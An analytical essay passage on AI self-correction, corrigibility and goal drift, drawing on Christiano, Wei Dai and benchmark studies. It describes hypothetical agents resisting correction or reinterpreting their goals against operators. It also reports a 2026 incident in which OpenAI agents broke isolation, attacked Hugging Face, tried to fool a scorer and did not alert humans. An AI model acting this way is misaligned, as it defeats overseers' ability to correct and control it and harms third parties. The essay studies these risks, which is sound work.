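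Southan replied that the disagreement is about what it is to have a goal, and that short-sightedness has nothing to do with his argument. He and a reader discussed another example, in which Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. The reader counted this as a failure, because on Monday she can foresee a refusal that conflicts with the goal she still has. Southan disagreed, writing that "goal abandonment does not dissatisfy anything", because by Tuesday the goal is no longer hers.

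Southan's way of counting failures has a strange consequence if the agent also tries to minimise them. If Ronya keeps the goal and is too full to eat one time in ten, she should expect 0.1 failures per slice offered, compared with none if she abandons the goal. She would then have a reason to give up every goal she might fail at, much like the hedonistic chess player. When a reader compared the two arguments, Southan denied that his was about hedonistic agents, and he could reply that an agent can be rational without minimising failures. But then he still has to explain what having a goal commits an agent to. One reader said that a goal without any desire to see it achieved is hardly a goal, and Southan said he was writing another paper on this question.

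Even if Southan and colleagues are right, AI systems may keep their ends for other reasons. A reader in the thread pointed out that people often care about things the way Gandhi cares about avoiding murder, that current AI systems seem to as well, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible but replied that it is a weaker basis than Omohundro and Bostrom wanted, since they meant their claims to cover any likely superintelligence, including one quite unlike people or present-day AI.

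The self-correction argument can survive on this weaker basis, but anyone who uses it must then defend the assumption of a fixed objective separately from the agent's capability. If the objective can change, an agent has two ways to remove an error in its means. A paperclip maker that throws away a third of its wire could learn to recycle it in the furnace, or it could stop wanting paperclips. A hedonistic agent would stop wanting paperclips, since it can give itself a perfect score without recycling any wire.

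## An assistant that tries to help and misjudges how

If capable agents correct their own errors in means, designers only have to give an agent the right end and make sure it keeps that end. Paul Christiano has proposed dividing the alignment problem in roughly this way.

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who is doing their best. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or not realise the employer would mind it. More knowledge would make them a better assistant, but Christiano wouldn't call them more aligned, because he uses the word only for motives. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property intent alignment.

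Suppose an AI assistant buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned, because it wants what the operator wants, whatever that is, and is mistaken about what it is. (Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of "wants what the operator wants". On the *de re* reading, the assistant would have to want oranges.) Buying apples is therefore an error in means, and the assistant should stop as soon as it learns that the operator prefers oranges.

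Christiano leaves such errors out of his definition because he thinks they are much less urgent and probably need different techniques. People who like his division add that an AI system that is trying to help could make mistakes, but is much less likely to cause human extinction, because to avoid that it only has to understand a few basic facts, such as that people don't want to be killed or have all their belongings taken.

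He admits that the definition is extremely imprecise. It is unclear what it means for an AI system to try to do something, and "what H wants" is even harder to define. One critic asks about a system that infers its operator's wishes from their behaviour but makes bad assumptions about how people behave, and so arrives at an entirely wrong goal. It is hard to say whether this system is trying to help and failing or trying to do something else.

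### The pear tree

Suppose Alice asks her household robot to get the garden ready for a party. An old pear tree is diseased and drops fruit on the terrace, and she has often complained about the wasps it attracts. The robot concludes that she wants the tree gone and cuts it down while she is at work. But her grandmother planted the tree, and Alice would have paid a great deal to save it.

The robot's end is to do what Alice wants, so this is a mistake by its own standard, and it has a motive to correct the mistake once she points it out. Loosemore argued that any superintelligence would repair itself when its makers objected. His argument needed an agent with the kind of end that Christiano's assistant has.

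The design doesn't ensure that the robot detects its mistake. It gives the robot a reason to look for evidence about Alice's wishes, but she had never mentioned her grandmother, so there may have been nothing to find. The robot could have asked. Christiano expects an aligned assistant to decide whether to ask by considering how important the decision is, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. In a simple version, it asks if

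$$p \times L > c,$$

where $p$ is its probability of being wrong, $L$ is how much is lost if it is, and $c$ is the cost of interrupting.

Suppose an interruption counts as a loss of 1. If the robot is 80% sure about the apples and a wrong guess counts as a loss of 3, the expected loss is 0.6, so it rightly goes ahead without asking. If it is 95% sure about the tree and losing the tree would count as a loss of 1,000 for Alice, the expected loss is 50, so it ought to ask. But the robot thinks of the tree as a bit of gardening and puts the loss at 10. It calculates an expected loss of 0.5 and starts cutting without asking. It has applied the rule correctly to a bad estimate. Christiano acknowledges that an aligned assistant can make this kind of mistake too, for example by misunderstanding when it is all right to interrupt.

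The design also doesn't ensure that the robot can fix a mistake in time. If Alice mentions the apples at breakfast, she can have oranges by lunch. But if she comes home to find that the robot has cut down her grandmother's tree, she won't get the tree back, even if the robot corrects its belief immediately and never touches another tree without permission. The design gives the robot the right standard and a motive to correct its mistakes, but whether it finds out in time depends on what Alice happens to have said, how well it judges what matters to her, and whether its first serious mistake is one it can undo.

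### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A more powerful assistant could make a much worse mistake. Christiano's list of errors an aligned AI might make includes building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

In a discussion of Christiano's essay, one reader described a system that combines a faithful imitation of a helpful person with an oracle, a superintelligent machine that answers questions. The imitation means well but carelessly asks a question that sets the oracle working towards something terrible. A defender of Christiano's division first called this a clear failure of competence, because the imitation neither wanted nor foresaw the result. The reader objected that once the oracle starts on its harmful project, the system as a whole is no longer trying to help. Christiano answered that the combined system isn't aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such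 questions.

The example shows how an error in means can become an error in ends. When the imitation asks the question, it is mistaken only about how to help. Afterwards, the oracle pursues an end other than helping, and any skill it has at correcting its own plans makes the outcome worse.

The usual reply is that an assistant that knows it might be wrong should avoid drastic, irreversible actions until it has learned more. Critics answer that the assistant can't always tell which actions those are without already knowing what people value. Cutting down the pear tree is a permanent loss if Alice cares about that particular tree, but not if she would be just as happy with another one from a nursery.

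Defenders don't think the assistant needs a perfect definition. Most employees roughly know what they can do on their own and what they should clear with a manager. An AI system could likewise check before doing anything that people would find crazy, and take on new kinds of work gradually. This seems a good answer for the garden, since almost anyone would expect to be asked before somebody cut down a mature tree. It helps less with unprecedented actions, where neither the assistant nor its operator knows what to be careful about.

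### A fault that the agent wants repaired

Christiano gives a further reason for optimism in *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls an agent corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct any mistakes they made, stay informed about what it is doing, and keep control of their resources. He claims that such an agent tends to become more corrigible over time, so designers only have to get close enough to corrigibility at the start.

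Most agents prefer successors that share their own preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences will usually pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve.

Suppose Alice likes her house at 19 degrees, and two agents behave identically at first, both setting it to 21. The first agent wants the house at 21, so it has a reason to build successors that want the same and to stop Alice from reprogramming it. The second wants whatever temperature Alice prefers and wrongly believes that this is 21, so it has a reason to build a successor that is better at finding out what she prefers.

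Christiano compares the usual picture of alignment to walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal. He thinks corrigible agents are more like walkers at the bottom of a ravine, who drift back to the path after a small mistake. He also thinks an agent doesn't need a very accurate model of people to predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. He expects its predictions to improve as it becomes more capable.

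This doesn't apply to an agent that accepts correction only as a means to some long-term goal. If that goal differs slightly from its overseer's, correction threatens it, and the agent and overseer become adversaries. Christiano also says that learned corrigibility can fail in unfamiliar situations, and that being corrigible doesn't protect an agent from this. He writes that some small changes to a mind would undoubtedly knock it off course, and calls his argument "not at all formal".

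One critic describes an agent that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it refuses to cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. The exception will almost never apply, so the agent looks more than 99.9% corrigible. But it will resist attempts to remove the exception, because a supervisor who removed it might endanger the frogs. The critic accepts that, on some definition, a 95% corrigible agent would help people make it fully corrigible, and thinks finding such a definition would be very useful.

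The agent that is wrong about Alice's favourite temperature welcomes correction because its error is in its means, but the agent that protects frogs doesn't, because its end is slightly wrong. Christiano's claim is therefore the self-correction argument applied to an end that refers to somebody else's wishes. Designers still have to make that end refer to the right thing, as they do with the machine that wants whatever its makers meant by happiness. They can't confirm that they have done so just by scoring behaviour, because a corrigible agent and a deceptive one can take the same actions.

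### The supervisor's best friend

An agent might also start out corrigible and later stop being so. The critic with the frogs imagines an AI that is always trying to understand its supervisor better. It reads another psychology textbook and realises how much she loves her best friend. It then reads a book on consciousness, which argues that her mind contains a little copy of this friend when she empathises with him. The AI has an instinct to adopt her attitudes, so it begins to care about him for his own sake. One day it wonders what it would do if she tried to hurt him, and is horrified. It resolves to help her always, except in that case. The case is very unlikely to arise, but the AI is no longer corrigible.

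A defender of Christiano's claim replies that the AI went wrong because it falsely believed that its supervisor's feelings about her friend would never change. A false belief can make an AI fail at any objective. An AI built to make money might decide that it would earn more if it enjoyed its work, make itself enjoy it, and end up working constantly for no pay. On this view, the story is a reason to worry about goals drifting in general, but no special reason to be pessimistic about corrigibility.

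The critic answers that the AI never believed the supervisor would always love her friend. If it had, it wouldn't have needed an exception. Its goals shifted slightly when its instincts interacted with a new way of understanding the world. Wanting to keep its goals wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because an agent can't know how a new thought will change it until it has had the thought, and by then it may not want to change back.

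The defender expects more intelligent agents to be better at keeping their goals stable. A toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble its brain is in serious trouble, but an adult who knows what the buttons do can avoid them. The critic doesn't dispute that enough intelligence might solve the problem, but he worries about whether an agent becomes able to protect its goals before or after it becomes dangerous. He suggests, among other things, keeping an old copy of the agent that can reverse later changes, much like the unmodified reviewer that might limit the damage from self-modification.

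The defender is right that false beliefs and drifting goals aren't a special fault of corrigibility. But Christiano claimed that corrigibility has the special advantage of repairing itself. If an agent can reason its way out of being corrigible, just as it can reason its way out of making money, then corrigibility repairs only the mistakes the agent makes while it is still corrigible.

### Better engineers than philosophers

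Alice knows at once that felling the tree was a mistake, but there are other mistakes that neither the assistant nor its operator can recognize. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has argued for many years that such mistakes could ruin the future even if AI systems have good motives. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) summarizes his view that a good long-term future seems to depend on correctly answering many philosophical questions, which people find very hard. People could try to answer them before building advanced AI. They could also try to solve what Wei Dai calls metaphilosophy, which would mean understanding philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into AI. Or they could build corrigible AIs and hope that enough users care about philosophy to answer the questions correctly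 eventually.

He doubts that corrigibility is enough, because AI tends to help first with the activities people understand best in mathematical or computational terms. Scientific calculation and chess benefited early. Moral philosophy may be among the last to benefit, since people can't say exactly what they are doing when they try to work out their values, or how they would recognise a correct answer. Companies may widen the gap by spending more on technical ability, which customers want more.

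An assistant with this mix of abilities could do harm while trying to help. It could invent entertainment that people can't resist, or give them power faster than they can learn to use it well. If people ask it about ethics, it might give arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Asking the operator for guidance would have saved the pear tree, but it is not a reliable safeguard here, because the question itself might change the operator's values for the worse. The operator would then approve of the result, and the assistant would take the approval as evidence that it had done well.

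Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who replied to Wei Dai, is more hopeful. He argues that overseers who worry about their values changing can tell the assistant, and a corrigible assistant would then take care not to corrupt them. If metaphilosophy is the most promising approach, the overseers and the assistant can work on it together. Wei Dai responds that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI with poor philosophical ability may not help much with it, particularly compared with how much it speeds up technology.

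Shah points out that philosophy has always progressed more slowly than technology, so the relevant question is whether AI makes the gap grow faster than it otherwise would. He suspects the gap might even shrink. People are only just capable of philosophy, whereas some animals manage a little technology, so AI may have more room to improve on human philosophy than on human technology. He calls these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong. Wei Dai thinks the most obvious way to speed up philosophy with machine learning is riskier than leaving it to people, and that nobody has proposed a better one.

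Christiano agrees AI may speed up technology more than philosophy, but wants to treat this as a separate problem. He thinks designers don't have to settle every philosophical question before they build AI, as long as the AI doesn't lock in the answers. In 2018 he guessed that work on how people's values change would be about ten times less cost-effective than work on AI motives. Wei Dai thought the risk of a well-motivated AI corrupting human values was about as large as the risk from a badly motivated one, and put both above 20% if superhuman AI arrives soon. Neither had much evidence for these numbers.

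Separating the problems is a reasonable way to divide up research, but it is less reassuring as a prediction of what a well-motivated agent will do, because the agent's competence has to include the particular skill that would reveal its mistake. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Wei Dai also discusses "illegible problems", crucially important issues that almost nobody has noticed. An operator who hasn't noticed such a problem can't tell an assistant to watch for it. The assistant has to be good enough at philosophy to notice it unprompted, and even superhuman engineering skill might not help at all.

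### An agent that isn't sure what it wants

These replies all assume that the assistant still wants to help. Omohundro and Bostrom would expect it to protect that end. A forum user asked whether an AI might instead realise that people had supplied its goals, wonder whether to keep them, and use its greater intelligence to choose better ones. One reply was that wanting to choose one's own goals is itself a rather specific goal. An agent that only wants paperclips doesn't care where that desire came from.

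Wei Dai nevertheless thinks there is a chance that intelligent agents will commonly amend their goals. Perhaps nobody can build a highly intelligent AI with fixed final goals. All practical AIs above a certain level of intelligence might be somewhat confused about what they want, as people are, and have to work it out by something like philosophical reasoning. Such an agent would be finding out what its end is, like Petersen's paperclip maker deciding whether staples count. The argument that an agent would lose by giving up a definite end therefore doesn't apply to it.

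In 2025 an alignment researcher argued that agents built from language models may well be in this position. He imagined SuperClaude, a helpful, ethical agent that can carry out long tasks. Training has taught it to behave well, pursue any goal a user gives it, and solve problems by reasoning. It is collecting reviews of a product, and has split the task into separating genuine reviews from fake ones and useful reviews from useless ones. When it finishes sorting, it asks itself why it was doing that, and remembers that it was trying to judge the product. It then asks why it was judging the product, and remembers the user's request.

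Usually the assistant will stop there and hand over the results. But it could ask why it was following the user's request. It has learned that misunderstanding the larger goal leads to useless work, so the question is sensible by its own standards. The answer isn't written down, because training produced only tendencies to behave in certain ways. The assistant might conclude that its goal is to be helpful, harmless and honest, as its makers intended. It might also conclude that avoiding harm matters most and requires forcing people to be safe, or that being helpful only means following whatever text it is given, with no need for humans.

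One reason to expect a good outcome is that an agent that behaves well is more likely to settle on decent goals, just as a kind ten-year-old is unlikely to grow into a sadist. Another is that its training on users' requests might stop it from questioning them. The researcher takes these points seriously, but notes that children have instincts for empathy that a language model may lack. When the agent considers what its goals would imply if it ran the world, it reasons about situations very unlike those in its training, and could reach conclusions that nobody tested for. He thinks the result is very hard to predict, and in September 2025 he knew of no experiment that had studied it directly.

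His argument is a problem for any plan that relies on self-correction. An agent that catches errors in its means has to keep checking whether each sub-goal serves the goal above it. This checking would stop a robot from continuing to sort reviews that no one needs anymore, but it also leads the agent to examine its final goal. If that goal is vague, the agent has to interpret it, and a more capable agent may just interpret it more thoroughly.

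The researcher adds that this reasoning might happen only once. When an agent notices that its goals compete for time and resources, it has a reason to decide which matter most and to make sure that its future selves agree. If SuperClaude did this while it still believed its goal was to follow its operator's wishes, it could preserve that goal better than its designers had. If it had already concluded that its real goal was to keep people safe, it would preserve that goal instead, and would treat an operator who asked it to stop as another person to protect.

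## What language-model agents do with their own mistakes

Nobody has built a superintelligence to study, and the nearest substitutes are agents built from language models. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and developers turn it into an agent by letting it run commands and read the results. These agents have become much more capable in a few years, so researchers can check whether they have also become better at correcting themselves.

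### Longer tasks

The best evidence that they have comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks that took from a second to many hours. They then had each agent attempt the same tasks about eight times, and fitted a curve to its results:

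$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The agent therefore has a 50% chance of success when $t$ equals $h$, which Kwa and colleagues call its 50% time horizon. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months.

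Time horizons have grown a lot since then. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

An agent's horizon can grow because it makes fewer mistakes or because it recovers from more of them. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes, METR's measure of this horizon includes the agent's own recovery during a run. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 1% of its steps, and any mistake it leaves uncorrected ruins the task. Its chance of success falls to 50% after 69 steps if it corrects nothing, and after about 690 if it corrects nine mistakes in ten. An agent that corrected nothing but made a tenth as many mistakes would also reach about 690. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that researchers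 need repeated runs to identify how often agents fail as a task goes on, because horizon curves alone don't show this.

Kwa and colleagues therefore also read the records of some failed runs. In 12 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. The later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failures. Kwa and colleagues list a greater ability to adapt to mistakes among the main causes of longer horizons, along with better reliability, reasoning and tool use.

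This partly supports the self-correction argument. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. o1 seems better than GPT-4 at detecting that an approach isn't working, but it doesn't always find another. The comparison is rough because o1 succeeded at more of the easy tasks, so its failures were on harder ones.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

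An agent that succeeds half the time isn't very reliable. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports METR's revised figures from March 2026, which give Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, a gap of a little under threefold.

A simple model would produce a gap of about that size. If an agent has the same small chance of ruining the task in every minute, its success rate has a half-life, an idea that *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies to METR's results. With a 50% horizon of $h$, the chance of success is

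$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h},$$

which is 80% when $t$ is $0.32h$. On this model, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would be 80% reliable on tasks of about 5 hours, but 99% reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Nobody has confirmed that last figure for any agent. Kwa and colleagues say that they have too few tasks to measure horizons confidently at very high success rates.

METR found that agents do worse on "messier" tasks, such as those that lack clear feedback or require the agent to find relevant information. Performance on messier tasks has improved at a similar rate, but the gap between messier and cleaner tasks is what one would expect if agents mostly correct mistakes that the task makes obvious. METR scores all its tasks automatically, and training by reward works best on tasks that a program can score.

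The times humans need for these tasks are uncertain too. On a small set of repairs to METR's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

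### Wrong in the same way or a different way each time

A model that fails a task twice may make the same mistake both times or two different ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually ran each question at least 30 times and divided a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, while one that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

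The erratic machine can detect its problem by answering the question several times, and the average of its answers is right. The stubborn machine will get 13 however often it checks, much as KataGo keeps rating its doomed rings as safe. Hägele and colleagues confirmed on a set of difficult science questions that averaging $E$ attempts divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged. But an agent can't average several attempts at something it can only do once, like sending an email.

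The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all 2025 models now well behind the best. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. In every setting, the models made less consistent errors on problems where they reasoned longer or took more actions.

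Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone could explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the inconsistency for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think better backtracking and error correction probably explain the reduction.

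Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent on the hardest, though that last trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface by repeatedly stepping downhill. Each network was then tested on a series of steps from a random starting point, with each step starting where the last had ended. Larger networks ended up closer to the bottom, but their bias (consistent error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error). In a made-up example, if a larger network cuts squared bias from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 4, total error falls from 18 to 5, but the inconsistent share rises from 50% to 80%.

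Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it steadily. That would be a problem for the self-correction argument, but these networks were trained only to copy the optimiser's next step. They were not rewarded for ending a whole run in the right place, so little in their training pushed them to become good at recovering from their own mistakes.

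### Criticism of the measure

In the forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that error-incoherence has little to do with what people usually mean by incoherence. It measures the type of error, not the amount. A model with very little variance and even less bias would count as almost completely incoherent even though it was hardly ever wrong, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thinks most of the paper's experiments show that consistency stays the same or improves as models get larger. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, errors became more consistent in four of five groups of questions.

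In the comments on that post, members of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications, especially for superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues revised their summary to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They stand by the finding about longer reasoning, which they consider extremely robust.

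*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but doubts that it reveals anything about the models. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long one can do so for nearly any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers no matter who was reasoning. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

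RobertM's point about amounts seems decisive for self-correction. Errors hurt an agent whether or not they are consistent, and larger models generally made fewer of them. Inconsistent errors are still informative, because a model that gets a question right on some attempts and wrong on others often has what it needs to answer correctly but sometimes fails to use it.

### The same mistake in someone else's words

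Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested directly for this kind of failure by showing models the same mistake from two sources. In one version, the user's message includes a wrong answer, for instance that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, Tsui inserts the wrong answer into the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and lets the model continue. A model that corrects the user's mistake but not its own can't be short of knowledge. Tsui measures the gap as

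$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is its own}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}.$$

If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own, its blind spot is 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower for its own errors. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models that developers hadn't trained to reason at length before answering. Claude Sonnet 4's was smaller but still large, at 41.4%.

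When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. Tsui thinks models rarely produce such words themselves because their training data seldom contains them. In the usual sets of example answers used for training, the typical example has no word like "wait" or "hold on" that signals a correction, while in sets written by reasoning models it has 30 or more. After Tsui trained a model on 5,306 examples of corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

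Inserted mistakes probably make the problem look worse than it is. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, no matter whose errors they appeared to be.

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its work in a new session, where the work looks like someone else's. Simply asking a model to think again can lower its accuracy, because it may change correct answers to wrong ones. For example, a model that gets 80 out of 100 questions right, then fixes half of its mistakes but spoils 15% of its correct answers, ends up with 78 right. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier research, found that self-correction works when reliable external feedback is available.

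### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Uncorrected errors can also make later errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words with a number for each. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

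Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right. To find the cause, they replaced the record of the model's earlier answers with one that contained a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. They suggest that a model learns in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and that the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake.

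Larger models could keep going for more turns but were still susceptible to this effect. In models trained to reason, which Sinha and colleagues call thinking models, reasoning before each answer kept earlier mistakes from affecting later answers. GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models can keep count reliably when they only have to add 1 each time and write down the result, so the effect depends on how much work each step takes.

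Being large and knowledgeable wasn't enough to make these models correct their own mistakes. Much of the improvement came when developers trained them to stop and reconsider. A more capable agent might arrange such training for itself, but the models in these experiments had no opportunity to.

### Seven hundred agents and a scorer that didn't exist

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through a particular security flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw offered no way in. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

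METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that most agents seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored them. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI analysing the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. According to the report, the agents had found a cheat within four hours that produced the correct flag for every task without breaking into the target. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

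As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up this check, so the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting their flags. If their end was a passing score, the whole effort was a mistake in means that came from the false belief that the check existed.

An agent could test the belief only by submitting a flag, and submitting usually ended its run before it could learn the result. This is much like the untried action in the discussion of AIXI. Some agents volunteered to submit early and tried to get information about the scorer to the others. One attempt revealed part of how the scorer was started. METR couldn't determine how the most ambitious attempt turned out.

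The false belief made other decisions worse. Agents that had seen their flag too early called themselves "poisoned" and expected the scorer to reject them whatever they did, so some agreed to risky experiments that would probably end their own runs. One still had a very large budget left and hesitated. It then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," although it could probably have passed.

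The agents corrected several other mistakes quickly. When a risky test apparently ended one agent's run, others warned everyone within minutes not to repeat it. Many agents blamed unexplained restarts on a shortage of memory, but dropped this theory when others reported restarts with plenty of memory free. An agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the ExploitGym targets. The agents it assigned to look found no connection, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack. In each case the agents soon got evidence against what they believed, but they got no such evidence about the scorer.

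### Whether any of them reconsidered

The attack wasn't part of any agent's assigned task, and many agents wrote that it was out of scope. METR used an AI system to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. By 13 July the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer they imagined. A large fraction had stopped running early on 12 July, probably for some outside reason, so METR couldn't say whether they would have succeeded.

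Much of this behaviour makes sense if the agent's end is a passing score, and an agent might well learn to want one if training rewards it for passing. The sacrifices fit this explanation less well, though an agent that thinks it has already failed has little to lose. Some agents also shared discoveries that didn't benefit them. It is hard to tell a means from an end by watching an agent, as with the one that collected useless keys, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour.

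Very few agents changed course for ethical reasons. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept investigating them. A third asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected. A more typical agent recognised that the attack was outside its intended scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. Many agents, like the machine with the dopamine drip, could tell what people would object to and carried on.

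These findings don't show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR studied mostly those that had found the message board during an incident that had already gone badly wrong. METR also used AI systems, which it describes as often unreliable, to read most of the material. OpenAI chose the period METR investigated and could remove confidential information from the report. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected strongly to these terms, although METR says it stands by its conclusions.

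### Extending the trends

RobertM thinks the experiment with imitation optimisers is almost no evidence about superintelligence. One of the researchers behind it replied in the comments that measured trends are likely to predict a superintelligence's errors better than thought experiments do, because trends in small models have often continued in much larger ones.

Betting that past trends will continue is reasonable for overall performance, since METR's horizons have kept growing through several changes in how developers build models, but it is riskier for particular kinds of error. The trend with model size in Sinha and colleagues' experiment suggested that models would always be misled by their own earlier mistakes, but training models to reason removed the effect. New methods could just as easily introduce errors that nobody has measured.

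An agent with a very long horizon still fails at many tasks. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that agents would reach a 50% horizon of a working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the gap they found between the 50% and 80% horizons stayed the same, such an agent would be 80% reliable only on tasks of about a week. All these measurements also require a person who knows the right answer or a program that can check it, and a superintelligence might do much of its work where people have neither.

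A more capable agent might also decide that fixing all its inconsistencies isn't worth the effort. In the discussion of RobertM's post, one reader points out that an agent intelligent enough to limit the damage from its inconsistencies could defeat a more consistent rival. Like Omohundro, the reader expects an agent with unbounded goals to work on its consistency early.
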